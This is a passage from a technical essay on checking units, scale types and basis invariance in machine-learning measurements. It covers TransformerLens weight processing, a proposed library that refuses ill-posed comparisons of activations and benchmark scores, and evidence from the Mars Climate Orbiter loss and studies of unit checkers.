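Two projects bring dimensional checks into machine learning. Phaethon's *Physics-Aware Metrics* describes error measures that carry physical units. If a model predicts speeds but the correct answers are accelerations, Phaethon raises an error, while scikit-learn would subtract the arrays and return a number. Phaethon also gives the mean squared error for distances as an area. But it labels a mean error of 3.33 kelvin as a temperature, so unlike the M-layer's aspects, the label doesn't distinguish a temperature difference from a temperature.

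In *Decidable By Construction*, Haynes (2026) proposes checking dimensions before a program runs. Some models are trained with a penalty for violating a physical law, such as the difference between a force *F* and mass times acceleration, *ma*. If a programmer writes velocity instead of acceleration, the proposed compiler rejects the expression. It can also check the derivatives used in training, because a derivative's unit is the output's unit divided by the input's. Unlike F#, the design keeps dimensional labels after type checking. *Dimensional Type Systems and Deterministic Memory Management* explains how the compiler then uses them when choosing number formats and allocating memory.

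Haynes provides worked examples and a plan for assessing the design. It covers physical dimensions, not the coordinates of a neural network. Like other unit checkers, both projects would miss an invalid comparison of benchmark accuracies.

### How TransformerLens changes the coordinates

TransformerLens is a library for studying the internal activations of language models. By default, its older loader rewrites a model's weights using the first four steps described in *transformer_lens.weight_processing module*. All the steps described there preserve the predicted probabilities in suitable models.

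| Step | What changes | Why the predictions stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Fold normalisation | gains and biases move into the next matrices | the next matrices apply them instead |
| Centre the writing weights | every residual vector loses its mean | LayerNorm would subtract the mean anyway |
| Centre the final matrix | all next-token scores shift by the same amount | probabilities depend only on differences between scores |
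| Fold value biases | a constant moves from the values to the layer's output | attention weights add up to 1 |
| Refactor attention matrices | queries, keys and values get a new basis | the matrix products stay the same |

Centring residual vectors can reverse the sign of their cosine. The vectors (4, 1, 1) and (1, 4, 1) have a cosine of 0.5. Subtracting each vector's mean, 2, from its coordinates gives (2, −1, −1) and (−1, 2, −1), whose cosine is −0.5. A model that applies LayerNorm before every layer and before the final matrix gives the same output for both versions.

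Some changes that preserve such a model's function therefore alter its residual cosines, although the permitted rotations do not. Researchers have to decide whether to remove the mean before computing a cosine. In a model with RMSNorm, removing the mean would change the output.

Folding affects attributions, which estimate how much each component contributes to a token's score. Suppose two components contribute (1, 3) and (2, 1) to the normalised stream, the gains are 2 and 0.5, and the token's direction in the final matrix is (1, 1). The true contributions are 2 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 3.5 and 2 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 4.5. If the researcher forgets the gains, the results are 4 and 3, which reverses the order. Folding prevents this mistake by multiplying the gains into the token's direction, which becomes (2, 0.5).

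Centring the final matrix changes attributions too. A component that adds 2 to every token's score contributes 2 to the score for "road" before centring and 0 afterwards. It contributes 0 to the difference between the scores for "road" and "street" in both cases. TransformerLens can calculate such differences, but the user has to supply the second token.

A head's values can be expressed in any invertible basis, and the documentation calls queries, keys and values "somewhat arbitrary intermediate terms". The refactoring step uses a fixed mathematical procedure to choose a basis in which the combined values have the same length as the head's output. The step is experimental and off by default.

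### The same name for different numbers

Version 3, released on 17 April 2026, introduced a loader that leaves the weights unchanged. According to *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026), the loader wraps models from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, so the project no longer has to reimplement every architecture. Users who want the old processing must call `enable_compatibility_mode()`. Larson, the library's main maintainer, intends to remove the older loader in the next major version.

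In both the older and newer TransformerLens loaders, `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre` refers to the residual stream as it enters the first layer. For a model with LayerNorm, the older loader returns centred vectors under that name, and the new one returns uncentred vectors unless the user turns the processing on, so a researcher who changes only the loading code may get different norms and cosines from otherwise identical code. The migration guide calls this new default the biggest change in behaviour.

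TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* explains which analyses need the processing and warns that the original weights give "different (wrong) attributions" in the logit lens, a method that reads intermediate layers through the final matrix. A comment in the example code for Tuned Lens, a related tool, instead tells users to turn folding off because the tool applies the final normalisation itself. In both cases, users have to read the instructions to know which coordinates they need.

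TransformerLens checks whether some processing steps are valid for a model. Its *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py*, which shows the older loader's source code from May 2026, contains exceptions for several architectures. For example, OLMo 2 normalises after its layers instead of before them, so the loader switches off folding and the centring of writing weights, prints a warning and continues.

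Some models limit their final scores with a curve that flattens out at high values. TransformerLens's newer loader won't centre the final matrix of these models because centring shifts every score by the same amount, which changes the gaps between the scores after the curve is applied. With a limit of 30, the curve turns a score *x* into 30 tanh(*x*/30), so scores of 60 and 30 become 28.9 and 22.8, which are 6.1 apart. If both scores were first lowered by 45, they would become 13.9 and −13.9, which are 27.7 apart.

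These exceptions amount to a small table of admissible transformations, but the library uses the table only to preserve the model's outputs. It doesn't report which readings the permitted steps will change.

The stored activations don't record the processing either. In the June 2026 code shown in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/ActivationCache.py* (2026), a cache contains the activations, a reference to the model and three yes-or-no fields. The fields record whether the arrays have a batch dimension and whether each of two kinds of embedding is present. A comment suggests deleting the reference to the model if the user doesn't need it.

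Even the model only partly records how its weights were processed. When the older loader folds LayerNorm, it changes the normalisation type in the model's settings from "LN" to "LNPre", but this doesn't show whether it also centred the weights. The new loader's `compatibility_mode` marker becomes true even if the user asks for the old names without any processing. The new loader also changes the weights in place, so if a researcher stores activations, turns on the processing and stores them again, both caches refer to the same model, but only the second matches its current weights.

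### Other interpretability libraries

SAELens, a library for sparse autoencoders, came closer to recording the basis in its 2024 releases. An autoencoder's configuration could include the options used to load the language model, such as whether to centre the writing weights. When these options were present, SAELens printed a warning with the recommended loading command. But they were recorded only with the autoencoder, so a user could still apply the autoencoder to activations from a model loaded differently.

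*INTERPRETO* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, December 2025) introduces Interpreto, a library that finds concepts in a model's activations and estimates how much each part of an input affects the output. In the paper's example, the user specifies a model, a layer and whether to store activations for each token. Its description of this workflow does not mention folding, centring or any record of the coordinates.

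For a classifier, Interpreto can explain a class's raw score, its probability or the logarithm of its probability. It uses the raw score by default because the other two also depend on the scores of other classes. But adding the same amount to all the raw scores doesn't change the probabilities, so the default depends on an arbitrary choice of that amount.

Suppose two classes have the weights (3, 2) and (1, 2), and the input is (1, 1). One available method multiplies the input by the gradient of the first class's score, which gives the two parts of the input importances of 3 and 2. Centring the weights changes them to (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the importances to 1 and 0. The second part of the input now appears irrelevant, although the classifier's probabilities are the same. Using the logarithm of the first class's probability instead of its score gives 0.24 and 0 in both cases.

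In *TDHook*, Poupart (2025) compared seven interpretability libraries by criteria such as the number of built-in methods and the models they support. The criteria did not include whether a library records the coordinates of its activations. Poupart also reimplemented each library's introductory task, but couldn't exactly reproduce TransformerLens's caching, because that library changes the model.

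None of these tools checks whether a requested reading would change under an admissible change of basis, and none refuses a reading whose basis is unknown. The search covered only TransformerLens's code and documentation from 2026, the papers on Interpreto and TDHook, one example from Tuned Lens, and older releases of SAELens. A newer release, a less prominent library or a laboratory's private software could include such a check.

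## How would a library decide what to refuse?

A library that refused readings with an unknown basis or procedure would need four parts: labels that stay attached to a value, rules for combining the labels, a standard form for claims about activations, and an experiment that tests invariance directly. Published work contains a version of each. The design below combines these parts. It is not a released tool, and the messages and figures in its worked session are invented.

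In this design, the library labels values from the start but gives a verdict only when a user asks to report a number. Until then, users can calculate and plot whatever they like, so the library doesn't hinder the exploration that Velleman and Wilkinson defended.

### What each value carries

The same list of numbers can stand for different things. Yao and colleagues give the example of the "refusal direction" found by Arditi and colleagues, which is the difference between two average activations. In one experiment, Arditi and colleagues add this vector to a model's activations, so its length matters. In another, they remove the activations' component along the vector, so only the line through the vector matters. If the whole residual stream doubles in scale, the added vector has to double too, but the line stays the same. Software that stores only a plain array has no record of which rule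 applies.

Yao and colleagues want every claim about a representation to specify which changes of basis merely redescribe the representation, what type of object the claim is about, which procedure produced it, and what the claim asserts. The library's record adds the quantity kind and scale type from metrology.

| Field | Attack success rate | Steering vector |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 0.05 | 4,096 coordinates |
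| Quantity kind | attack success rate | displacement of activations |
| Scale type | absolute (one count divided by another) | ratio (zero means no change) |
| Procedure | prompts, attempts, judge, counting rule | difference between mean activations on two sets of prompts |
| Model | name and version | checkpoint, and how the loader processed its weights |
| Site | none | residual stream entering layer 20 |
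| Transformation rule | none | *v* becomes *Dv* |

A central register, like the M-layer's for physical quantities, would list the permitted changes of basis for each site in each architecture, so users wouldn't have to work out the transformation rule. Each value would then need only a few short codes that point to entries in the register.

Part of the record for evaluation scores also exists. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* describes EveryEvalEver, a shared format with fields for the source of a result, the model, the generation settings and the interpretation of the score. A tool converts logs from the evaluation frameworks Inspect, lm-evaluation-harness and HELM to this format. The format accepts blank fields so that incomplete records aren't lost. A refusing library could accept them too, but it would have to treat a blank as unknown. If two results are both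 missing the judge's name, the library can't treat them as having the same judge.

The procedure field needs the most detail. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines an attack success rate through a threat model with three components: a criterion for undesirable responses, a distribution of harmful requests, and the conditions of the attack, such as the attacker's resources. The judge and the list of prompts only approximate the first two. The definition also needs a rule for combining attempts, and that rule can leave unstated which responses the judge examines. After 20 attempts at a prompt, the judge can examine all 20 responses, or a separate program can select the most promising one for the judge. The second method can miss a success that the first would find.

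### How the labels combine

Each operation computes a label for its result from the labels of its inputs.

| Operation | Effect |
|---|---|
| Add, subtract or average activations from one site | keeps the transformation rule |
| Multiply an activation by a probe | cancels the dependence on the basis |
| Take the cosine of two activations | weakens the guarantee to rotations and uniform rescaling |
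| Read one coordinate | makes the result depend on the basis |
| Divide each coordinate by its standard deviation | makes the result depend on the basis |
| Subtract one interval-scale score from another | cancels the dependence on the zero |
| Divide one interval-scale score by another | makes the result depend on the zero |

In a chain of operations, the most restrictive step limits which changes of basis the library can allow. Yao and colleagues describe an analysis that estimates a direction, compares it with another by cosine, and then uses a norm to set the strength of an intervention. The estimate is compatible with any invertible change of basis, the cosine only with rotations (including reflections) and uniform rescaling, and the norm only with rotations. Without a separate proof about the whole analysis, the library can guarantee the analysis's conclusion only under rotations.

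Two values are comparable if they have the same quantity kind and scale type and were measured by matching procedures. Activation vectors must also come from the same model because each model has its own basis, but attack success rates need not, since they are usually meant for comparing models. Yao and colleagues add that two claims about different types of object can both be correct without supporting each other, so a successful probe is not automatically evidence for a steering vector.

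If the labels differ, the library looks for a registered conversion, such as percentages to fractions. If it finds none, the user has to write a cast, for example a rotation that maps one model's activations onto another's. The library prints every cast with the result and counts it as a choice the result depends on.

```
evaluate(operation, inputs):
    if the operation needs matching labels and they differ:
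        apply a registered conversion or the user's cast
        if there is neither, stop and list the differences
    depends = choices the inputs depend on
              + choices this operation or a cast adds
              - choices this operation cancels
    return the number, depends and all casts so far

report(request, named_choices):
    evaluate each step of the request
    if a step stopped:                       refused
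    if depends is empty:                     invariant
    if named_choices covers all of depends:  relative to those choices
    otherwise:                               refused
    after a refusal, print the missing choice
    and the nearest well-posed question
```

For a benchmark score, the filled-in procedure field supplies the named choices, so the library would print most scores, along with the procedure each is relative to, without extra work from the user.

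### Why step-by-step tracking refuses sound results

A calculation can end in an invariant even if each step depends on a choice. *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist, 2026) examines metrics that rate how well a network is trained from its weights alone. One of them is the largest eigenvalue of *W*ᵀ*W*, where *W* is a layer's weight matrix. In a two-layer ReLU network, multiplying the first matrix by a positive number *b* and dividing the second by *b* leaves the output unchanged, but it multiplies the first layer's largest eigenvalue by *b*² and divides the second layer's by *b*². If these eigenvalues are 4 and 9, *b* = 10 changes them to 400 and 0.09. Their average rises from 6.5 to about 200 while the output stays the same, so the average can't measure the quality of training.

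Mason-Williams and colleagues add that averaging over both layers never helps, but this isn't true of the logarithm of the largest eigenvalue, another metric on their list. The first layer's logarithm rises by 2 ln *b* and the second's falls by the same amount, so their average stays at 1.79. (It would change if each neuron had its own factor, which ReLU also permits, so the verdict depends on the stated set of transformations.)

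A checker that marks each value only as "invariant" or "dependent" would refuse this average because both logarithms are dependent. Allen's procedure would also refuse it, since it accepts logarithms only of values that don't depend on the conversion table. A checker with richer types can accept the average. In Atkey and colleagues' system, adding a value that shifts by *t* to one that shifts by −*t* gives a value that doesn't shift.

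The covariance-weighted similarity *u*ᵀΣ⁻¹*v* has the same problem. The activations *u* and *v* depend on the basis, and so does the covariance matrix Σ, so a simple checker refuses the result. A richer type records how each object changes:

| Object | After the change of basis | Type |
|---|---|---|
| activation *u* | *Du* | one upper slot |
| probe *w* | *D*⁻ᵀ*w* | one lower slot |
| covariance Σ | *D*Σ*D*ᵀ | two upper slots |
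| inverse covariance Σ⁻¹ | *D*⁻ᵀΣ⁻¹*D*⁻¹ | two lower slots |

When a product joins an upper slot to a lower one, *D* cancels with its inverse and both slots disappear. In *u*ᵀΣ⁻¹*v*, the two lower slots of Σ⁻¹ join the upper slots of *u* and *v*. No slots remain, so the result is invariant under every invertible *D*. The weighted cosine is also invariant because it is built from three such products. The ordinary dot product *u*ᵀ*v* joins two upper slots, which is valid only if *D* is restricted to rotations.

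The slots also let the checker catch the usual fix for a Σ that has no inverse, which is to add a constant *c* to its diagonal. The added matrix would need two upper slots to match Σ, but it stays the same in every basis, so the checker can accept the sum only if *D* is a rotation. Even uniform rescaling is ruled out, because it changes Σ but not *c*. Karasan avoids this problem in a similar calculation by setting the constant to a tenth of the average variance, so that it rescales with the data.

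Allen's types already handle matrices whose entries have different units. A matrix that maps one state of position and momentum to another has pure numbers on its diagonal, and its other two entries are in seconds per kilogram and kilograms per second. The determinant multiplies those two entries, which cancels their units, so the checker accepts it as a pure number. For changes of basis, Atkey and colleagues' abstraction theorem would cover the slots once somebody proved that each basic operation follows its stated rule.

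Some sound results would still fail the check, as they do in Allen's procedure, since no practical checker can recognise every cancellation.

### A test that needs no types

The library can also change the arbitrary choice and see whether the number moves. Some physicists look for unit errors this way. Their program gives the metre, the kilogram and the second random values at the start of each run, and if two runs disagree, the calculation contains a mistake in its units. For a neural network, the test has five steps:

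1. Draw a random transformation from the site's permitted set and adjust the weights to compensate.
2. Run the original and transformed networks on the same prompts. If their outputs differ by more than rounding error, stop.
3. Recompute the metric on the transformed network with the same data and random seed.
4. Repeat with new transformations, and report the median and largest change.
5. As a control, rerun the metric on the original network with a new random seed.

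Karasan used essentially this procedure on a method for deciding whether a retrieved passage contains the evidence needed to answer a question. The method's first step is to choose how many principal components of the passage's activations to keep. It shuffles each coordinate's values independently and keeps the leading components whose variance exceeds what the shuffled data produce.

The shuffling makes the result depend on the basis. Suppose all the variation lies along the first axis. Shuffling that coordinate doesn't change its variance, so the component doesn't exceed the reference and the method keeps nothing. After a rotation by 45 degrees, the same variation is split equally between two coordinates that rise and fall together. Shuffling removes this correlation and leaves about half the original variance in each direction, so the method now keeps the component.

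Karasan applied five transformations to each of five language models and tested them on three sets of questions. The most likely output tokens didn't change on ten check prompts, and the log-probabilities differed by less than 0.0001. But in the median comparison, the number of components changed for 79% of passages and the final decision changed for 26%. In the control, a new random seed changed none of 1,200 decisions. Two alternative scores built from dot products changed by at most 0.00000005. They distinguished passages with the evidence from those without it about as well as the original method, so in this case invariance didn't reduce accuracy.

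This gap makes it easy to choose a tolerance in 32-bit arithmetic, but rounding errors are much larger in 16-bit formats. The library could calibrate its tolerance by also computing a quantity known to be invariant, such as the product of a probe and an activation. If a metric's relative change is a hundred times that of the product, rounding is unlikely to be the cause.

The size of a change also depends on which transformations the library samples. Karasan's rotations tended to spread variation evenly over the coordinates, which is probably why the number of components fell about four times as often as it rose. At sites that permit every invertible matrix, such as an attention head's values, there is no uniform distribution over these matrices. The library would have to report how strongly its matrices stretch the space, because Cain found that cosines change more with more stretching.

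A large change proves dependence if the transformation is admissible and the outputs agree, but finding no change doesn't prove invariance. For example, the question might be whether coordinate 17 exceeds 100 in a residual vector of length 150 with 4,096 coordinates. After a random rotation, that coordinate is typically about 150/√4,096 = 2.3, so the answer would almost certainly be "no" for all of a million random rotations. But a rotation that lines up axis 17 with the vector makes the coordinate 150. Testing the number behind a yes-or-no answer helps, because the coordinate's value would change visibly at the first rotation.

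The test also works for scales, where the library can add a random constant to every rating and recompute a ratio. The test can't replace the labels on benchmark procedures, because no formula converts a score with one attempt into a score with 20.

Mason-Williams and colleagues apply a looser version of the test to α, a metric that the rescaling by *b* doesn't change. α is the exponent of a power law fitted to a layer's eigenvalues, and its proponents associate values from 2 to 6 with good training. In small digit classifiers, resetting some layers to their weights from before training hardly affected accuracy but often moved α far outside that range. This is evidence against α as a measure of a model's accuracy, but it doesn't show that α depends on the basis, because the reset network computes a slightly different function. A library should therefore report "same accuracy" and "same function"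 as separate conditions.

### One session with five requests

A researcher is comparing two language models, A and B. Both use RMSNorm, with the gains folded into the weights, and their residual streams have the same width. The researcher first asks the library for the cosine between two steering vectors from the residual stream entering layer 20 of model A.

```
0.62  INVARIANT
under rotations and uniform rescaling of the residual stream,
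for networks with the same architecture
```

The library would refuse the same request for two vectors from an attention head's values, because that site permits uneven stretching. It would offer the covariance-weighted cosine instead and prompt the user for a dataset.

Next, the researcher requests the cosine between a vector from model A and one from model B.

```
REFUSED  The vectors belong to different models, and no conversion
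between their bases is registered.
Nearest question: on the same texts, how strongly do activations
along the first vector correlate with activations along the second?
To compare the vectors themselves, supply a map from B to A.
```

The suggested correlation is well-posed because it compares scores computed within each model, one per text, by taking the dot product of the activation and the vector. Rotating either model's residual stream leaves these scores unchanged, and rescaling it doesn't affect the correlation. The correlation shows whether the same texts score high in both models, but not whether the two vectors have the same effect when used for steering.

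If the researcher instead fits a rotation from B to A, the result might be "0.41, relative to a rotation fitted on corpus C, which explains 90% of the variance on new texts". The 90% figure matters because a rotation fitted to a few texts can match those texts well and fail on others.

The library could offer linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) to compare all the activations of the two models. For each model, linear CKA computes the dot product between the activations for every pair of texts, then it measures how well the two resulting tables agree. *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* (2026) proves that rotations and uniform rescaling don't change linear CKA but that uneven stretching generally does. Linear CKA therefore suits the residual stream better than an attention head's values.

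The third request is for "the deception coordinate" of model A, by which the researcher means coordinate 1,702 of the residual stream.

```
REFUSED  The value of a single residual coordinate depends on the basis.
Nearest question: what is the reading of a probe trained to separate
deceptive from honest statements? Name the labelled dataset.
Alternative: report "coordinate 1,702 of checkpoint A, native basis".
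```

The alternative is useful to someone who wants to know why training made this coordinate unusual. Its label omits "deception" because the register has no procedure linking the coordinate to deception. The probe's label would likewise be "score of a probe trained on dataset D". The library can check that the probe's reading is invariant, but not that the dataset captures deception.

The researcher then subtracts model B's attack success rate (10% with one attempt per prompt) from model A's (64% with 20 attempts per prompt).

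```
REFUSED  The numbers of attempts differ (20 and 1).
Nearest question: what are the rates with one attempt per prompt?
The log for A contains the necessary data: A 5%, B 10%.
```

The subtraction that the library refused would have made A look far more vulnerable than B, but when both are measured with one attempt, B's rate is twice A's. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this mistake to judging a new medical treatment by its two-year survival rate and the standard treatment by its three-year rate. No statistical test can correct the mistake, because the two rates estimate different quantities.

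The library can answer the replacement question because A's log keeps the outcome of every attempt. If *s* of *n* attempts at a prompt succeeded, the estimated chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − C(*n* − *s*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. With 2 successes in 20 attempts, the chance for five attempts is 1 − 8,568/15,504, or 45%. Averaging over the prompts gives the attack success rate. The formula works only for *k* up to *n*, so B's single attempts can't provide a rate for 20. It also assumes independent repetitions of the same attack, which rules out an attacker who learns from failures.

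The last request is for the ratio of two Elo ratings, 1,320 for A and 1,200 for B.

```
REFUSED  The ratio (1.10) depends on the zero of the rating scale.
Nearest question: what are the predicted odds that A beats B?
Answer: 2.0 to 1, from a gap of 120 points.
```

The library can construct a replacement like this mechanically. Atkey and colleagues prove that a function of several points that doesn't depend on the origin is equivalent to a function of their displacements from one of the points. So any number computed from ratings that stays the same when the zero moves can also be computed from the gaps between each rating and one model's rating. The library can therefore require a reference model and replace every rating with its gap from that model's rating. It must also check that the ratings come from the same leaderboard, since another leaderboard may have a different zero.

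### When a declaration is wrong

Every verdict depends on the declared set of transformations. Yao and colleagues argue that users shouldn't be free to shrink this set. If the architecture permits a change of basis, a claim about the model's function must still hold after that change. The library's register would therefore supply a minimum set for each site, which users could enlarge but not reduce. A user interested in one checkpoint could still name its native basis, and the verdict would then be "relative to a named choice".

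The register can be wrong. Suppose it lists every rotation for a model with LayerNorm, which permits only those that preserve the all-ones direction. The random test then changes the model's outputs and stops at step 2. The opposite mistake is harder to notice. If the register lists only rotations for an attention head's values, every sampled transformation preserves the outputs and the cosine never changes, so the library wrongly certifies the cosine as invariant. Maintainers could look for such gaps by trying transformations outside the listed set whenever they add an architecture. If stretching one coordinate and compensating in the weights leaves the outputs unchanged, the set is too small.

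Enlarging the set has a drawback too. Someone comparing two models might want a similarity score that stays the same when either model's activations are multiplied by any invertible matrix. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) shows that such a score gives the same result for any representation with at least as many coordinates as the dataset has examples. With 1,000 texts and 4,096 coordinates, an invertible matrix can generally turn one model's activations into the other's exactly, so the score can't distinguish similar models from dissimilar ones.

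Scale types have no equivalent of the output check, so whoever produced the ratings has to declare whether the gaps between grades are equal. The library should store that person's name with the declaration. The library can still detect some false declarations. Perrier points out that a scale exists only if the underlying comparisons obey certain axioms, such as transitivity. If people usually prefer model A to B, B to C, and C to A, no set of ratings can reproduce all three preferences, and the library could report the cycle before fitting any ratings.

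### Refuse or warn?

Existing reporting tools mostly flag problems with a score but still report it. *Evaluation Cards* presents a reporting layer that adds a comparability signal to evaluation scores, with separate displays for researchers and other readers. It covers 101,843 results from 5,816 models.

The library is justified in refusing to print a number when it has established that the number depends on an unspecified choice. Any value it printed would be arbitrary, and the user can usually fix the problem by adding one line. The checker's failure to prove invariance is not enough reason to refuse. In that case, the library could run the random test and print the number as "relative to this checkpoint's basis; no change in 20 sampled transformations". If the number changed, the library would refuse to print it until the user specified the basis.

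Too many unnecessary refusals would give users a reason to work around the library. It therefore needs an override like the `as!` cast in Gator, but one that marks the result. After an override, the difference between the two attack success rates would print as "54 points, unchecked: 20 attempts against 1". It's unclear from the design alone whether users would read such a mark or respond better to a refusal.

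### Labels outside the library

A program that has passed Allen's type check can safely discard its unit labels because nothing unchecked can enter it. A spreadsheet has no such protection, so once a cell holds a bare 0.64, anyone can subtract 0.10 from it.

The exporter should therefore write the essential choices where a spreadsheet will keep them. A column heading could read "attack success rate, 20 attempts, judge J2, prompt set P v3", much like sacreBLEU's signature, followed by an identifier for the full record. If someone loads the table back in, the library uses the identifier to restore the labels. If the identifier is missing, the number loads with unknown fields, and the library refuses to compare it until someone fills them in.

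For a press release, the library could generate a sentence instead of a number: "Attackers obtained prohibited output on 64% of 500 prompts, with 20 attempts at each." An editor could still shorten this to "a 64% attack success rate," which omits the number of attempts, and no software could prevent that. A reader could recover that number only if the release also included the identifier and the developer had published the record.

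## Do such checks catch errors, and do people use them?

Programmers have had unit checkers for decades, so there is evidence on which mistakes the checkers find, how much work they take and why most programmers don't use them. Developers of these checkers often cite the unit mistake that led NASA to lose the Mars Climate Orbiter in September 1999. The mistake was in a file passed from one program to another, and unit labels are easy to lose in such transfers.

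### The Mars Climate Orbiter

The orbiter controlled its orientation with spinning wheels, which gradually built up momentum. It fired small thrusters to slow the wheels, and each firing also pushed the spacecraft slightly off its path. A contractor's program on the ground calculated the impulse of each firing (force multiplied by time) and wrote it to a file, which navigators used to work out the spacecraft's course. According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), the specification for the file required newton-seconds, but the program wrote pound-seconds.

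A pound of force is 4.45 newtons, so an impulse of 44.5 newton-seconds appeared in the file as 10, and the navigation software treated it as 10 newton-seconds. Each error was small, but the spacecraft's lopsided solar panel made the firings 10 to 14 times as frequent as the navigators expected.

For the first four months, format errors made the files unusable, so the navigators relied on emails for the times of thruster firings. They began using corrected files in April 1999 and saw within a week that something was wrong with the modelled firings. They couldn't measure the error directly, because their Doppler data showed only motion along the line of sight from Earth, and most of the thrust was perpendicular to it. They discussed the problem by email instead of filing a formal report, and nobody resolved it. The spacecraft also calculated the same firings in metric units and sent the results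 to Earth, but the navigators learned of this only long after launch.

The last course correction aimed for a closest approach of 226 km above Mars. Over the following week, the estimate fell to between 150 and 170 km, and an hour before arrival it was 110 km. The orbiter could survive at 80 km. When the navigators later repeated the calculation with the right units, they got 57 km.

A unit checker inside the ground program might have found nothing wrong, because a program that uses pound-seconds throughout is consistent. The navigation software was also consistent, because its programmers expected newton-seconds, so the units needed to be checked in the file. A checker that tracked only dimensions would have missed the error even if it had examined both programs together, since the two units have the same dimensions.

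| Check | Would it have caught the error? |
|---|---|
| Unit types inside each program, plain numbers in the file | No |
| A file-writing function that accepts only newton-seconds | Yes, if the program's own units were labelled correctly |
| Unit labels that the program copies into the file and the reader compares | Yes |
| A file heading that someone types from the specification | No, because the heading would read "newton-seconds" |
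| A test of both programs together on a firing of known strength | Yes, because the result would be wrong by a factor of 4.45 |

The investigators found no sign that anyone had run the last of these checks. In NASA's *Lost In Translation* (2009), Tom Gavin of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory blames "the failure of us to look at it end-to-end and find it". The navigators corrected the software for the next spacecraft, the Mars Polar Lander, which reached Mars on the right course but crashed because of unrelated software problems.

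### How many mistakes do checkers find?

One disaster doesn't show how common unit errors are. Ore, Detweiler and Elbaum (2017), in *Lightweight Detection of Physical Unit Inconsistencies without Program Annotations*, looked for them in 213 open-source robotics systems with 934,124 lines of code. These systems exchange data through shared libraries with documented units. Ore and colleagues spent three to four days listing the units of 246 quantities in the libraries. Their tool inferred the units of other variables from that list, so the systems' developers didn't have to declare any units.

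The tool found inconsistencies in 11% of the systems. It reported high confidence if all the units involved were known, and low confidence if some weren't, for instance because a formula contained a bare constant. Ore and colleagues then checked every alarm by hand.

| Confidence | Real inconsistencies | False alarms | Share that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 40 | 6 | 87% |
| Low | 64 | 107 | 37% |

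A real inconsistency isn't necessarily a bug. In 33 of the 40 high-confidence cases, a variable had more than one unit, often because a programmer had reused it or stored something other than what the documentation specified, and such code can still work. Only seven cases involved adding or comparing incompatible quantities. In one clear mistake, code for a robot called Romeo added metres to square metres when calculating a distance. Its developers fixed the mistake as soon as Ore and colleagues contacted them.

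Ore and colleagues also showed eight examples to robotics researchers and received ten responses from six laboratories. The researchers called the inconsistency a problem in 56% of their answers and a possible problem in 34%. The number of errors the tool missed is unknown. The tool probably missed some, since Kate, Ore and colleagues (2018) observed that it assigned units to only a small fraction of the relevant variables outside the shared libraries.

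Unit errors can have serious consequences in machines that move. *SA4U*, which presents a checker for drone firmware, cites studies in which unit errors made up over 10% of the bugs, and over 30% of those errors caused crashes.

*Incremental units-of-measure verification* (Danish, Orchard and Rice, 2024) describes a checker for Fortran, a language common in scientific computing. Allen recounts that applying it to the Weather Research and Forecasting model revealed an equation that converted grams to micrograms by multiplying by 10⁻⁶ instead of 10⁶, which made the result too small by a factor of a trillion.

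A checker that only compares unit labels can't detect an upside-down conversion factor. If a programmer labels the factor "micrograms per gram", the checker accepts either the correct number or its inverse, just as F# accepts a wrong number of grams per kilogram. If the factor has no label, the checker can flag the line, but a person still has to check the number.

There is more research on ordinary type checkers, which catch mistakes such as treating text as a number. *Assessing the Type Annotation Burden* (Ore, Elbaum and colleagues, 2018) cites several of these studies. Gao and colleagues found that type annotations help detect 15% of bugs in open-source JavaScript projects. In an experiment by Prechelt and colleagues, programmers with a type checker introduced fewer defects and removed them faster. Spiza and colleagues found that type names made programming interfaces easier to use even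 when no checker enforced them. Labels on AI scores might therefore help readers even if the software never refused anything.

### What a declaration costs

Many checkers need programmers to declare at least some units. To measure how hard this is, Ore and colleagues recruited 71 people with programming experience through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. After passing a short test, the participants read pieces of robotics code, drawn from a pool of 20, and chose the unit of a highlighted variable from 21 options. Some questions included a suggested answer, with a warning that it might be wrong.

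| Suggestion | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 51% (71 of 138) |
| Correct | 73% (103 of 142) |
| Incorrect | 28% (39 of 137) |

A correct answer without a suggestion took 136 seconds on average. At that rate, correctly labelling 100 variables would take almost four hours. Programming experience made no significant difference, but clear names in the code seemed to help. Without a suggestion, everyone correctly labelled a variable that received its value from a function with "Quaternion" in its name. On two questions about angles in radians, 10 of 12 answers were wrong. The most common mistake was deciding that a variable had no unit.

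The participants hadn't written the code, and three quarters of them had less than a year's experience with robots or similar systems, so a program's own developers would probably do better. But people who compare published AI scores usually haven't written the evaluations either.

We can work out how good a suggestion has to be before it helps. If suggestions are right with probability *p*, the expected accuracy is

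0.73*p* + 0.28(1 − *p*),

which exceeds the unaided 51% only if *p* is above 0.51. The tool from the robotics study made a suggestion for 7 of the 20 variables and was right about 5 of them. A later experiment with 97 developers, *An Empirical Study on Type Annotations*, found the same unaided accuracy of 51%. It also found that showing three suggestions instead of one kept the benefit of a correct suggestion without the harm of an incorrect one. A measurement library that proposes a scale type should therefore offer several, perhaps with an example of what each would allow.

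These error rates would be a serious problem for a tool that relied on users for all its declarations. If a result depends on five declarations and each has an independent 73% chance of being right, all five are right only 21% of the time. But users don't have to supply every declaration. Evaluation software can record the number of attempts and the judge automatically, and specialists can list the permitted changes of basis once for each architecture, much as Ore and colleagues listed the units in the shared libraries once for all 213 systems.

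A person would still have to choose each scale type, and mistakes there are harder to notice than wrong units. A wrong unit often conflicts with another label in the program. If someone labels a distance in seconds, the checker will report an error when the program adds it to a length. But if an evaluator wrongly declares that ratings from 1 to 5 have equal gaps, the library will allow averages, and there may be no conflicting label to reveal the mistake. The participants' most common mistake was to choose "no units". The equivalent for scale types would be to declare a score a plain count, which would permit every operation.

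### Can software supply the labels?

Danish and colleagues reduce the work by asking for only some of the labels. In a formula for the height of a thrown ball,

*x* = ½*at*² + *v*₀*t* + *x*₀,

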